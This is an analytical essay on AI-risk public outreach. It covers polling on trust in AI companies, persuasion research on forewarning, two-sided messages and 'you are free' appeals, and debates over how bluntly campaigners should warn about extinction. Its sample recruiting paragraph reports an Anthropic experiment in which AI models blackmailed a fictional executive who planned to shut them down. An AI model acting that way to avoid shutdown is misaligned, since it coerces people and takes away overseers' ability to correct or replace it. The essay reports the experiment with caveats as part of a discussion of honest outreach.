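In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much", and only 3% said they had a lot. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* collects answers that suggest why. One respondent, a 75-year-old woman in New Jersey, thought many AI companies were trying to do good but might take shortcuts on safety because "profit is their bottom line".

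Distrust of this kind can make a warning more convincing. If people think companies will cut corners, they have more reason to fear what the companies are building and to want someone else to check it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73% were worried that AI firms had not done enough to prevent serious harm. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll also trusted neither party on AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough.

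Some of the warnings come from AI company leaders themselves. Politico's pollsters asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity. About half of adults thought these leaders genuinely believed it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The question comes close to asking whether people detect persuasive intent, and the answers suggest that a sizeable minority do.

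In the two polls, 74% of adults distrust AI leaders and about 50% think their warnings are sincere. If the polls describe the same public, these groups must overlap, so at least about 24% of adults distrust AI leaders but think they are sincere. A person might believe an executive who says his product is dangerous, and trust him less because he keeps building it.

The Politico question measures whether people suspect insincerity, which is only part of persuasive intent. An executive can believe what they say and still hope to win customers or favourable laws by saying it, and the reported answers don't cover that motive.

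Politico could check its poll responses to see whether people who suspect that executives' warnings about AI are marketing also see less risk. If they do, the suspicion may have led them to dismiss the danger, or they may have already dismissed it and come to suspect marketing as a way to explain why executives keep bringing it up.

### The missing question about safety organisations

The 74% figure doesn't measure distrust in everyone who talks about AI. A person who distrusts OpenAI's chief executive might trust a nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models, or might assume that the nonprofit is colluding with the company. The movement's ties to Anthropic give people reason to be unsure. The 86% who support independent safety standards evidently want some check on the companies, but the question doesn't show whom they would trust to set them.

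The trust questions in these polls are about company leaders and political parties. The evidence on AI risk outreach therefore lacks data on how much the public trusts campaign groups, safety researchers and people who resign in protest, and on what the public thinks they want. A safety organisation could be losing credibility while concern about AI rises, and these polls would not show it.

A pollster could start to fill the gap by adding one question. They would ask a random half of the sample why they think AI executives warn about extinction, and ask the other half the same about nonprofit campaigners. The options should include sincere belief, money, attention and political influence, and respondents should be able to choose more than one. Respondents should also be able to answer that they have never heard of such campaigners, which may well be the most common response.

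### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

In Rethink Priorities' poll from June 2023, an estimated 59% of American adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. The organisation then asked a new sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the answers of the 342 who disagreed. Researchers recorded the reasons in each answer, and one person could give several.

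| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of the eight reasons concerns the motives of the people behind the statement. The list covers only recurring themes, so it could be missing a few complaints about motives. But it includes a reason that only two people gave, so such complaints were probably rare.

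The answers that came closest to suspecting persuasive intent were about tone. One person disliked the "fearful/pessimistic approach", and another thought the people who worry had seen too many science fiction films. Neither accused anyone of lying or having an ulterior motive.

Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but notes that people can reject the comparison and still think AI is a large risk. Younger people were more likely to say that other problems matter more (43% of those below the median age, compared with 28% of those above it), often with climate change in mind. These objections are to what the statement says, so a more trustworthy speaker wouldn't necessarily have resolved them.

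People don't always know why they disagree, and a person who distrusts the speaker may find it more respectable to say that climate change is more urgent. The objectors were also explaining their response to a single sentence in a survey, with no speaker present and nothing to join. They answered in 2023, before the paid videos and the accusations of 2026. If researchers asked a new sample the same open question now and even 5% of a similar number of objectors mentioned money or hidden motives, that would be about 17 people, enough to stand out from the 2023 results.

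## Message features that reduce resistance

Most people who explained why they rejected the 2023 statement on extinction disagreed with its content, so a more appealing speaker might not have persuaded them. But speakers can avoid giving listeners extra reasons to resist by admitting what they want, answering objections, leaving the decision to the listener, speaking against their own interest or making claims that anyone can check. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on adverts, health advice and requests for small favours, and hardly at all on AI risk.

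### Admitting what the speaker wants

When listeners can see that a speaker has something to gain, claiming to care only about the public makes her look as though she is hiding it. If she admits the gain, her words match what they already see.

*Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes a test of this idea by marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier. They had 160 students read about good works by unnamed companies. One was a software company that offered to pay employees who tutored people in using computers. In one version, the company said only that it hoped to ease a major social problem. In another, it admitted that it also hoped to expand the market for its software. The students said why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company on qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

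When a company's self-interest was obvious, students rated the company lower if it kept quiet about its motive, but admitting the motive didn't seem to hurt its rating. Silence lowered ratings most when students thought about the company's reasons before rating it. But students who hadn't spotted the self-interest thought less of companies that admitted it.

Admitting an intent to persuade should therefore help most when the audience is already suspicious. People at a talk with a sign-up form by the door can guess that the organisers want members, so the organisers lose little by saying so. Someone who reads a newsletter for its coverage of AI and jobs may not realise that the publisher hopes to interest her in extinction risk, and telling her might put her off. However, unlike the physics student, the students in the experiment never learned later of a motive they had missed, so the results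 don't show how much harm it does to leave a motive unstated if the audience later discovers it.

Forehand and Grier also measured opinions of the company, not whether students became more concerned about computer illiteracy. An admission at the start of a talk is a forewarning too, and in Wood and Quinn's analysis, people who had learned that a speaker meant to persuade them agreed with her less (*d* = −0.45). A speaker who admits her purpose could end the evening more trusted but less persuasive. That might suit a student organiser, who will see the same people every week for a year, better than a campaigner with a single 30-second advert. (A sponsorship label is a narrower admission, since it tells viewers who paid but not what the sponsor hoped they would do.)

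### Answering objections

A two-sided message includes opposing arguments, and a refutational two-sided message also includes replies to them. People who expect someone to try to persuade them tend to argue back, so a speaker who answers their best objection addresses something they were probably already thinking. If she states the objection without answering it, she may only help them argue against her.

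*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises meta-analyses by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. Across 42 studies, messages that answered objections were more persuasive than messages that ignored them (*r* = .08). Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without answering them were less persuasive than messages that ignored them (*r* = −.05). *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found the same ranking across 17 messages, so the result doesn't depend on how one particular message was written.

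The effect of raising objections seems to depend on whether the message answers them, and these opposing effects nearly cancel out when researchers combine them. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, report an average effect of −.002 across 107 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages. An organiser who read only that average would conclude that raising objections makes no difference.

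Answering objections has only a small benefit. The effect (*r* = .08) is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.16, less than half the average loss from forewarning (−0.38). The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but answering objections probably won't undo the whole effect of a warning.

Acknowledging counterarguments can fail if the answer to them is poor. Hawking's friend raised criticisms at an introductory fellowship and got thanks and an unsatisfying reply. This is roughly the in-person equivalent of a non-refutational message. Grace and Young's readers also mostly lowered their estimates of AI risk when a list of unanswered counterarguments followed the argument.

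Some objections to AI risk have no complete answer. For instance, a listener may say that nobody has a track record of predicting what superhuman AI would do. A speaker can reply that this uncertainty doesn't make AI safe, but she can't produce the track record. Going by the average, conceding the point would lower concern by about 2 points on the 100-point scale. That small loss seems worth accepting to avoid misleading people, and a listener who had already thought of the objection would notice if she left it out.

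### Leaving the choice to the listener

If people resist because a message threatens their freedom to decide (reactance), reminding them that they can say no should reduce the threat. The best-known version is the "but you are free" technique, in which someone asks a stranger for bus change, for example, and adds that the stranger is free to accept or refuse.

In a 2013 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter, telling people they are free to refuse a request looked like one of the better techniques available. O'Keefe and Hoeken analyzed his 42 effect sizes, which cover 22,233 participants, and found an average of *r* = .175.

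Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, then re-examined the evidence by combining 74 effect sizes from 52 experiments. They found an average effect of *g* = 0.44 (*g* is almost the same as *d*), and the technique worked better face to face than in other settings. But only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias. Their average was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40, which is compatible with a useful effect, no effect or a small harmful one.

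Fillon and colleagues also estimated that if researchers published every study of the technique, 6% would find a statistically significant effect. About 5% would do so by chance even if the technique did nothing. Published studies that found an effect may therefore have found it by chance. Most recent studies were also too small to detect the effect that Carpenter had reported.

Telling strangers "you are free to refuse" may work when asking for bus fare, but they only have to hand over some coins. A student who joins an AI safety group might change career, and is likely to spend much longer thinking about that than about whether the organiser used the phrase.

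A line at the end of a written message can also remind readers that the choice is theirs. Bessarabova (2010) tested such a line on messages about recycling in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*. The forceful message backfired, making people's attitudes to recycling less favorable and weakening their intentions to recycle. The closing line helped more after the forceful message than after the mild one, which it may even have made less persuasive. In a later experiment, such a line raised people's intentions to recycle after a forceful message and made no clear difference after a mild one. If the line does weaken mild messages, perhaps it is because readers who felt no pressure wonder why they are being told they are free to choose.

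An organiser who has already removed the commands from a leaflet may gain little by adding "the choice is yours". If the leaflet still makes a demand that needs softening, changing the demand would probably work better than adding that line.

However, a message can be so gentle that readers don't know what they are being asked to do. In *A case for directives*, Staunton, Alvaro and Rosenberg (2020) collected examples of forceful and mild wording from earlier experiments. One forceful message about exercise said readers "really must" do it, while the mild version said they "may want to consider more physical activity". They argue that clarity matters especially in mass campaigns, because someone reading a poster can't ask what it means.

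A message can be direct and still acknowledge the reader's freedom. In O'Keefe's meta-analyses, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than messages that left readers to work it out (*r* = .10, 17 studies), and specific recommendations were more persuasive than general ones by about the same amount (18 studies). The advantage of stating the conclusion didn't seem to depend on the audience's starting opinion, so there is little support for hiding it from people who disagree. A recruiter could say exactly what the group is offering and when applications close, without telling anyone that they must apply.

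The offer of a choice also has to be real. If organisers say "no pressure" and then send three reminders, students can reasonably conclude that the phrase was part of the pressure. Hawking's friend made a similar complaint when he called something "too EA".

### Speaking against one's own interest

An employee who warns about her own company risks her pay, her friendships and her next job. Listeners can't attribute her warning to personal gain, so they have more reason to think she means it. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal persuaded people when he argued for stronger courts, but not when he argued for weaker ones.

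Giving something up to warn the public makes a warning more persuasive only while people believe in the sacrifice. Suppose a listener starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that AI is seriously dangerous. Suppose also that employees with valuable shares would give them up to warn the public 40% of the time if the danger were real, and 4% of the time if it were not. A warning from one of them is ten times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's estimate should rise to about 71%.

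Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the sacrifice is fake, perhaps because a sponsor has promised to replace the money. If it is fake, the employee would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. Allowing for both possibilities, the listener should expect a warning 65% of the time if the danger is real and 47% of the time if it is not. Hearing one raises her estimate of the probability that the danger is real only to about 26%.

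That is slightly less than the 28% she reached after hearing an ordinary expert she half suspected. The sacrifice was much stronger evidence than the expert's opinion when she trusted both, but doubt weakens it more. Few sincere employees give up their shares, so someone who seems to have done so is more likely to be one of the fakes.

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who suspected that Jacob Coxon's resignation was staged had reason to discount both his warning and the shares he gave up.

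AI safety groups can also weaken this evidence by offering employees financial help. If a nonprofit offers to match the pay of anyone who resigns in protest, more employees may be able to speak, but each will have given up less. The nonprofit could reasonably decide that hearing from more employees is worth the weaker evidence, but it should then avoid presenting them as people who sacrificed everything.

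A sacrifice is also better evidence of honesty than of expertise, because someone can give up a fortune over a mistaken forecast. And the extra trust may not affect opinion for long. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined 54 data sets in which researchers measured people's attitudes at least twice after a message, the later time about two weeks afterwards on average. The source's credibility mattered most when people had no prior opinion and couldn't easily form one from the message itself, but in those conditions its effect faded quickly.

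Many people hearing about AI risk for the first time are probably in that position. Someone impressed by a resignation in September might return to her old opinion by October unless she also learned something about AI that she could remember and think through.

### Claims the audience can check

If a speaker cites a published test result or an incident report, listeners can look it up instead of relying on her honesty. Most won't, but they may reason that she would be foolish to lie about something so easy to check.

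Naming sources makes messages slightly more persuasive (*r* = .07, 13 studies), according to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. Most of these studies used sources that readers were likely to respect, and the few experiments with poor sources gave inconsistent results. Spelling out the steps and support behind a claim helps somewhat more (*r* = .14, 18 studies), even though each extra step gives a critic something else to attack.

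Strong arguments also have a greater advantage over weak ones when listeners are thinking hard than when they are barely paying attention. Forewarned audiences seem to resist mainly by thinking, so good evidence may be especially valuable with them, though this is an inference from two separate lines of research.

Ou and Ho (2024), in *Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions*, combined 85 studies of what makes people believe information. Belief correlated strongly with the quality of the message and the credibility of its source, but not significantly with people's knowledge of the topic. However, people who believe a claim for other reasons may also rate the argument for it as good, so improving an argument may not increase belief as much as the correlation suggests.

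A checkable claim can hurt a speaker's credibility if listeners look it up and find something she left out. For example, a listener who looks up Anthropic's blackmail experiment will find that the models had few legitimate alternatives. This confirms that the speaker was being fair if she mentioned it, but if she omitted it, the listener may wonder about the claims they haven't checked, since she left out the most awkward fact.

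No test result can show for certain what future models will do, but a speaker can at least tell her audience which of her claims are published results and which are her own forecasts.

### Prediction intervals and the search for a recipe

To find out whether organisers can combine these remedies into a recipe for a message that doesn't backfire, O'Keefe and Hoeken analysed 30 message design choices, using 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The typical difference between two versions of a message was about *r* = .10, or a *d* of 0.20, which is about 4 points on the 100-point concern scale.

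These figures compare one version of a message with another, so small differences don't show that persuasion is weak. Two talks could have similar effects whether both were excellent or both were useless. The figures may also be too high if researchers tended to publish the studies that found larger differences.

The average doesn't tell an organiser what to expect from her own leaflet, because the same change can help in one setting and hurt in another. A prediction interval shows how much the effect varies. If the next study resembles the earlier ones, there is about a 95% chance that its true effect will fall within the 95% prediction interval. A confidence interval is usually narrower, because it covers only the uncertainty about the average. Roughly, the prediction interval is

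average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects from one study to another.

The average effect of the "but you are free" technique is .175, with a 95% confidence interval from .140 to .209, so the standard error is about .018. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of likely effects in a new study, runs from −.008 to .346. This implies that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation (τ) of about .086, and this variation accounts for nearly all of the prediction interval's width. With another thousand similar experiments, researchers could estimate the average almost exactly, but an organiser would still be almost as unsure about the effect in her own case.

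The table shows O'Keefe and Hoeken's results for some choices that matter to AI risk outreach. Positive numbers favour the version in the first column.

| Version of the message | Studies | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, with or without answers | 107 | −.002 | −.277 to .273 |
| Names its sources | 13 | .072 | −.112 to .251 |
| Describes a stronger threat | 48 | .100 | −.396 to .551 |
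| Makes a specific recommendation | 18 | .101 | −.158 to .347 |
| Spells out its arguments | 18 | .138 | −.113 to .372 |
| Adds "but you are free" | 42 | .175 | −.008 to .346 |
| Offers more evidence | 31 | .225 | .040 to .395 |

Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included effects in both directions. A typical one ran from −.16 to .37. If true effects follow a bell curve, the message version that is better on average would do worse about one time in five. The interval for stronger threats was among the widest, so studies of frightening health messages offer very little guidance on whether a particular group should mention extinction.

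Advice about message choices remains uncertain even for particular situations, such as printed messages or female audiences. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 93 results for single conditions like these and 214 for pairs of conditions, and at least 97% of the prediction intervals in each set included effects in both directions. However, only half of the 30 choices had enough studies for this analysis, and the conditions were mostly ones that reviewers could easily identify from a research report. It is harder to find out whether the audience already suspected the speaker, which made a big difference in Forehand and Grier's experiment.

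Offering more evidence was one of only two choices whose prediction interval was entirely positive. The other was "disrupt-then-reframe", in which a seller confuses a customer, for instance by giving a price in pennies, and immediately says the price is a bargain. An AI safety group shouldn't want to recruit people while they are confused, however reliably the technique works.

O'Keefe and Hoeken advise choosing the version that does better on average, without expecting much from it. A group could also test its own messages. It would need about 780 people, split between two versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *r* = .10. The typical study in the analysis had 161. Student societies would again have to pool their results to reach 780.

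### A recruiting paragraph, rewritten

An invented student group might advertise its course on AI risk like this:

> The evidence is undeniable: AI is on course to wipe out humanity. There is no time left to wait and see. If you care about the future, you must join our fellowship by Friday.

The paragraph contains two kinds of wording that experimenters have used to provoke reactance, "undeniable" and "must". It doesn't mention any particular evidence, or explain what the group gets if people join. A more careful version might read:

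> We run this eight-week course because we think advanced AI could kill everyone, and we hope some of you will go on to work on preventing that. We're worried partly because of a 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which some AI models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut them down. The researchers had blocked almost every other option, so we can't tell from the result how often models would do this in ordinary use. But training hadn't ruled it out, and companies are trying to build far more capable models. You can read Anthropic's report at the link below. We meet once a week, and applications close on Friday. It's up to you whether to apply, and you can come to Thursday's open meeting first.

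| Change | Evidence for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Says what the group hopes for | Students gave lower ratings to companies that kept quiet about an obvious motive | Readers who suspected nothing may like the group less |
| Links to a report | Naming sources: *r* = .07 | The report contains an awkward fact that the group left out |
| Answers an objection | Refutational messages: *r* = .08 | Readers find the answer weak |
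| Says what joining involves | Specific recommendations: *r* = .10 | The Friday deadline still looks like a sales tactic |
| Replaces "must" with "up to you" | Commanding language increases reactance (*r* = .20); "but you are free" has *g* = 0.44 overall but 0.11 in the most reliable studies | Organisers keep chasing people who say no |

The group can't add these numbers together to predict how much better the new version will do. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on combining message features. In studies of other kinds of intervention, such as techniques for changing health habits, combining techniques was sometimes better than using a single one, sometimes worse and sometimes no different.

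The new version is also more than four times as long, so some students who would have read three alarming sentences on a poster will walk past this one. The group could put the first and last sentences on the poster and the rest on its website, as long as the poster still includes what the group hopes for.

### Candour as a tactic

A sceptical student might say that the second paragraph is just better salesmanship. The group included admissions and replies to objections because it had read that they work. If it had read that flattery works better, it might have started the paragraph by flattering her.

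The student has a point, because the group wants to persuade her and chose its words partly to do so. But some persuasion tactics still work when people understand them, while others don't. Customers who realised why a seller was quoting prices in pennies would probably be annoyed rather than confused. A student who knows why the group answered an objection can still judge whether the answer is good. The experiments in *Beyond Skepticism* likewise suggest that thinking about a speaker's tactics can raise trust when the tactics are credible.

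*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* argues that persuaders often do better when they follow the rules of fair argument by stating their conclusion, supporting it and answering objections. If so, a group has to choose between honesty and success less often than it might fear. But the paper doesn't claim that fair argument always succeeds or that dishonest tactics never work. It notes that a persuader with poor arguments has a reason to discourage people from examining them.

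The student can learn more about the group's motives from what it does when candour is likely to hurt its case. In Forehand and Grier's study, unsuspecting students thought less of companies that admitted their self-interest. Messages that concede an objection without answering it are also slightly less persuasive on average. In both situations, a group that is candid only because candour works would keep quiet, while a group that is candid on principle would speak up anyway.

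Groups can also be candid about small things while hiding larger ones. In the rewritten paragraph, the group admits that it hopes some readers will work on AI risk. If its funder also judges it by how many of them do, the group could add a sentence saying so. It would probably lose a few applicants, but students would have a better reason to believe the rest of the paragraph.

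## The dispute over how openly to warn, and whom to address

The rewritten recruiting paragraph opens with the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone. Many people who believe this would have opened with jobs or children, and some would rather not recruit the public at all. Most of them want stricter rules for AI, but they disagree about outreach partly because they expect listeners to notice different things.

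### Saying the alarming thing

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that people should say what they believe about AI's dangers "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat the danger as obvious and serious if the speaker does.

He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry, and that it might start within three years.

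Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to propose tougher rules. After the governor vetoed it, one drafter concluded that a milder bill might have passed, while Soares thought the bill had been too timid. National politicians were discussing AI rules as a gift to big companies or a handicap in the race with China, which suggested to him that they hadn't understood what the rules were for. He argues that the request for annual reports looked "fishy" because people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for that.

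He admits that the veto fits both views. His other evidence is advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private wouldn't do so in public. Those members may have liked the plain warning but expected others to react badly to it.

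Soares defends blunt content but accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. A speaker can therefore follow his advice without using the commanding language that provokes reactance. For example, "I think this will probably kill us, and here is why" is very blunt but leaves listeners free to disagree.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching officials, goes further in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026). He thinks most officials and members of the public haven't heard about extinction risk. He says other policy groups worry about respectability because they wrongly assume that persuasion is the hard part. Listeners may still detect persuasive intent in a briefing from a group that wants a ban, but they can at least tell what the group wants them to believe.

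### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend leading with harms that people already recognise. Their evidence includes their message test and Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the international summit that followed. Searches rose only in August 2025, with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic.

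They hope that anger about a particular harm will push officials into broader measures that would also help against catastrophes, such as testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a single agenda. But they call this spillover "not guaranteed", since officials might stop at age limits for chatbots.

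The easier it is to win support for laws against familiar harms, the less spillover the plan needs. Suppose a campaign about jobs and children has a 40% chance of winning a law, and a campaign about extinction has a 15% chance. If the extinction campaign's law would always cover catastrophic risk, the other campaign does more about that risk only if its law would have more than a 37.5% chance of covering it too (0.15 ÷ 0.40). These numbers are invented, and they leave out the value of protecting jobs and children for their own sake.

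Trippenbach and colleagues list as one of the plan's limitations that opponents may dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They don't list the reaction of a parent who joins because she is worried about chatbots and later learns that the organisers mainly fear extinction. She could feel that the organisers had used her worry about her child to recruit her, even if everything they told her about chatbots was true.

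### Avoiding a mass movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that AI safety has two assets, credible experts and genuine public support for regulation, and that a mass movement would endanger both.

Leicht's example of genuine support is the defeat of a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill. He thinks they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. A politician who hears from 5,000 people about AI takes them as a sign that many more feel the same way. If she finds out that a funder organised the 5,000, she learns less from them about everyone else, just as a listener learns less about a danger from an expert who is paid to warn of it. Leicht fears that she would then also discount people whom nobody had organised.

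He also has objections that don't depend on suspicion. Movements need simple demands that last, but the most useful AI rules keep changing with the technology. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable. Members who joined because they dislike technology companies might also take over the movement.

Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Trippenbach and colleagues want something similar and say they partly agree with him. But narrow groups can also look like a front. Leicht had warned in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in May 2025 that obvious political opportunism can hurt AI policy, and a safety funder that suddenly takes an interest in artists' copyright could look opportunistic.

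Opponents have since made the accusation Leicht predicted. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the hostile partisan newsletter Dossier, accuses AI safety campaigners of building a fake grassroots movement to win over the right. The article isn't evidence that officials believed the accusation.

### Building a coalition

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, takes the opposite view. ("Normies" are ordinary people outside the AI world.) It says the field has kept to itself for too long and needs allies who care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

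John Sherman, who runs two groups that warn the public about AI, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that campaigners must take "side roads" to get there. This approach has the same weakness as leading with jobs, because listeners may later find out that the campaigner was steering them toward extinction risk.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, wants a coalition for a different reason. He sees job losses and surveillance as symptoms of a few unaccountable people gaining too much power, and extinction risk as part of the same problem. In a coalition, the people affected by job losses and surveillance would speak for themselves. A union official who warns about layoffs isn't using them as a pretext, whatever her allies think about superintelligence. A coalition can therefore lead with jobs more honestly than a single safety group can, as long as the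 union has a real say in what the coalition demands. Otherwise, the union's members may look like the paid actors in the headphone advert.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests going to unions, churches and town halls and admitting to an agenda, which it describes as the well-being of all humanity and sentient life. That is honest, but a union member might reasonably ask for a more specific description of the agenda.

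Staying out of public view can look suspicious too. Transformer quotes the researcher Richard Ngo as saying that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, because acting on those motives tends to lead to the same outcomes as deliberately seeking power. Leicht replies that a coalition that takes up every cause will end up dropping extinction risk, because other causes' demands are easier to meet. He also admits he has no solution to the gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

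People who want to address the public also disagree about how to start. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* recommends newspapers, podcasts and comedians, and warns that early protests could make "those crazy fringe protestors" the first thing people learn about AI risk. One commenter answered that small protests are the only way to get big ones. Another remembered joining large protests in Germany that hadn't grown out of smaller ones. A third pointed out that many workers have bosses who push AI tools that don't work, so a speaker who says AI is improving fast may sound like the boss, and those workers might distrust her warning as a sales pitch.

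### When an extreme group helps a moderate one

A movement's extreme wing can change how people see its moderates, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The moderates may look more reasonable by comparison, or people may hold the extremists' behaviour against the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the description of another group in the movement. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it made radical demands.

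Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a London motorway in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from roughly 50% to 53%. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so the protest may not have caused the rise.

However, in six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published in 2020, extreme protests lowered support for the movement that carried them out. The two sets of results are compatible, because the 2020 experiments measured opinions of the protesters' own movement and the later ones measured opinions of a separate, moderate group. Moderates benefit only if people see them as a separate group from the extreme protesters.

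Cathy Rogers, who worked with Ostarek on the survey, describes both possibilities in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025). Insulate Britain's road blockades were unpopular, she says, but they drew attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then won policy changes. She also warns that violence can bring down a whole movement.

AI safety groups have less reason to expect radicals to help moderates. Their most extreme members mostly make radical demands but use legal tactics, the combination that didn't help moderates in the 2022 experiments. A group asking for safety audits therefore can't count on seeming more reasonable because MIRI says everyone will die. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates who look clearly distinct from them, but doubts that moderate AI safety groups would look distinct, partly because they share funders with the radicals. Separate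 funding, staff and names might help, as might openly disagreeing with the radicals, if the disagreement is real.

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Participants in the experiments read descriptions of two groups, but many people who saw this news had probably never heard of PauseAI or of more moderate groups, so they could easily blame everyone who warns about AI.

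The Center for AI Safety had already faced a milder version of this problem with Sherman. It parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. Cutting ties quickly was one way for the center to look distinct from him, but critics can easily remember that it hired him.

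### Whether the request fits the warning

Soares expects listeners to punish a gap between what a speaker says and what she believes. The case for leading with jobs depends on listeners not noticing the gap or not minding it much. They can look for it by comparing the harm a speaker describes with the remedy she asks for.

A speaker who says everyone will die and then asks for annual reports fails this comparison. So does one who talks about layoffs and then asks for tests of whether models can escape human control, since those tests wouldn't save anybody's job. The second speaker could also ask for something that would help workers, or explain that she has two worries and the tests address the other one. Many people have both worries, and it isn't dishonest to start with the one a listener shares.

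The closest evidence is Forehand and Grier's experiment, in which staying silent about a motive hurt companies only when students could already see the motive. If the same is true of campaigners, hiding a fear of extinction should do the most harm with audiences who already suspect it, such as reporters and congressional staff. But the companies stood to make money, whereas a parent who learns that a campaigner is privately terrified of superintelligence might think her odd without suspecting her of greed.

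Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing people the same message about chatbots and children from a real group, telling a random half that the group's founders worry most about extinction, and asking everyone whether they trust the group and support its proposals. If trust hardly differed between the two halves, the case for saying the alarming thing first would be much weaker.

### Experts, voters and time

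Embarrassing the experts does a movement serious harm if officials mostly follow experts, but little harm compared with being ignored if they mostly follow voters. Trippenbach and colleagues think experts and lobbyists decide the issues that voters don't rank highly, and they expect industry lobbyists to win those contests over AI. Leicht puts more weight on expert credibility, but his best example counts partly against him. He credits popular opposition, channelled through right-wing figures such as Steve Bannon, with defeating the proposed ban on state AI laws.

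The strategies also differ in how long they need public concern to last. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the effect of a politician's statement about AI had disappeared about two months later. If public concern about AI risk fades like that, a book or film will matter most just before officials make a decision, while a union that meets every month can keep reminding its members. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised people to prepare for the period right after the November 2026 midterms and get something passed before the next primaries.

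Coalitions are slow to build. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. It took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, to end the slave trade, and about three more decades to abolish slavery. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years can't wait that long, which may be why some campaigners prefer to alarm people before organising them.

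### The November 2026 midterms

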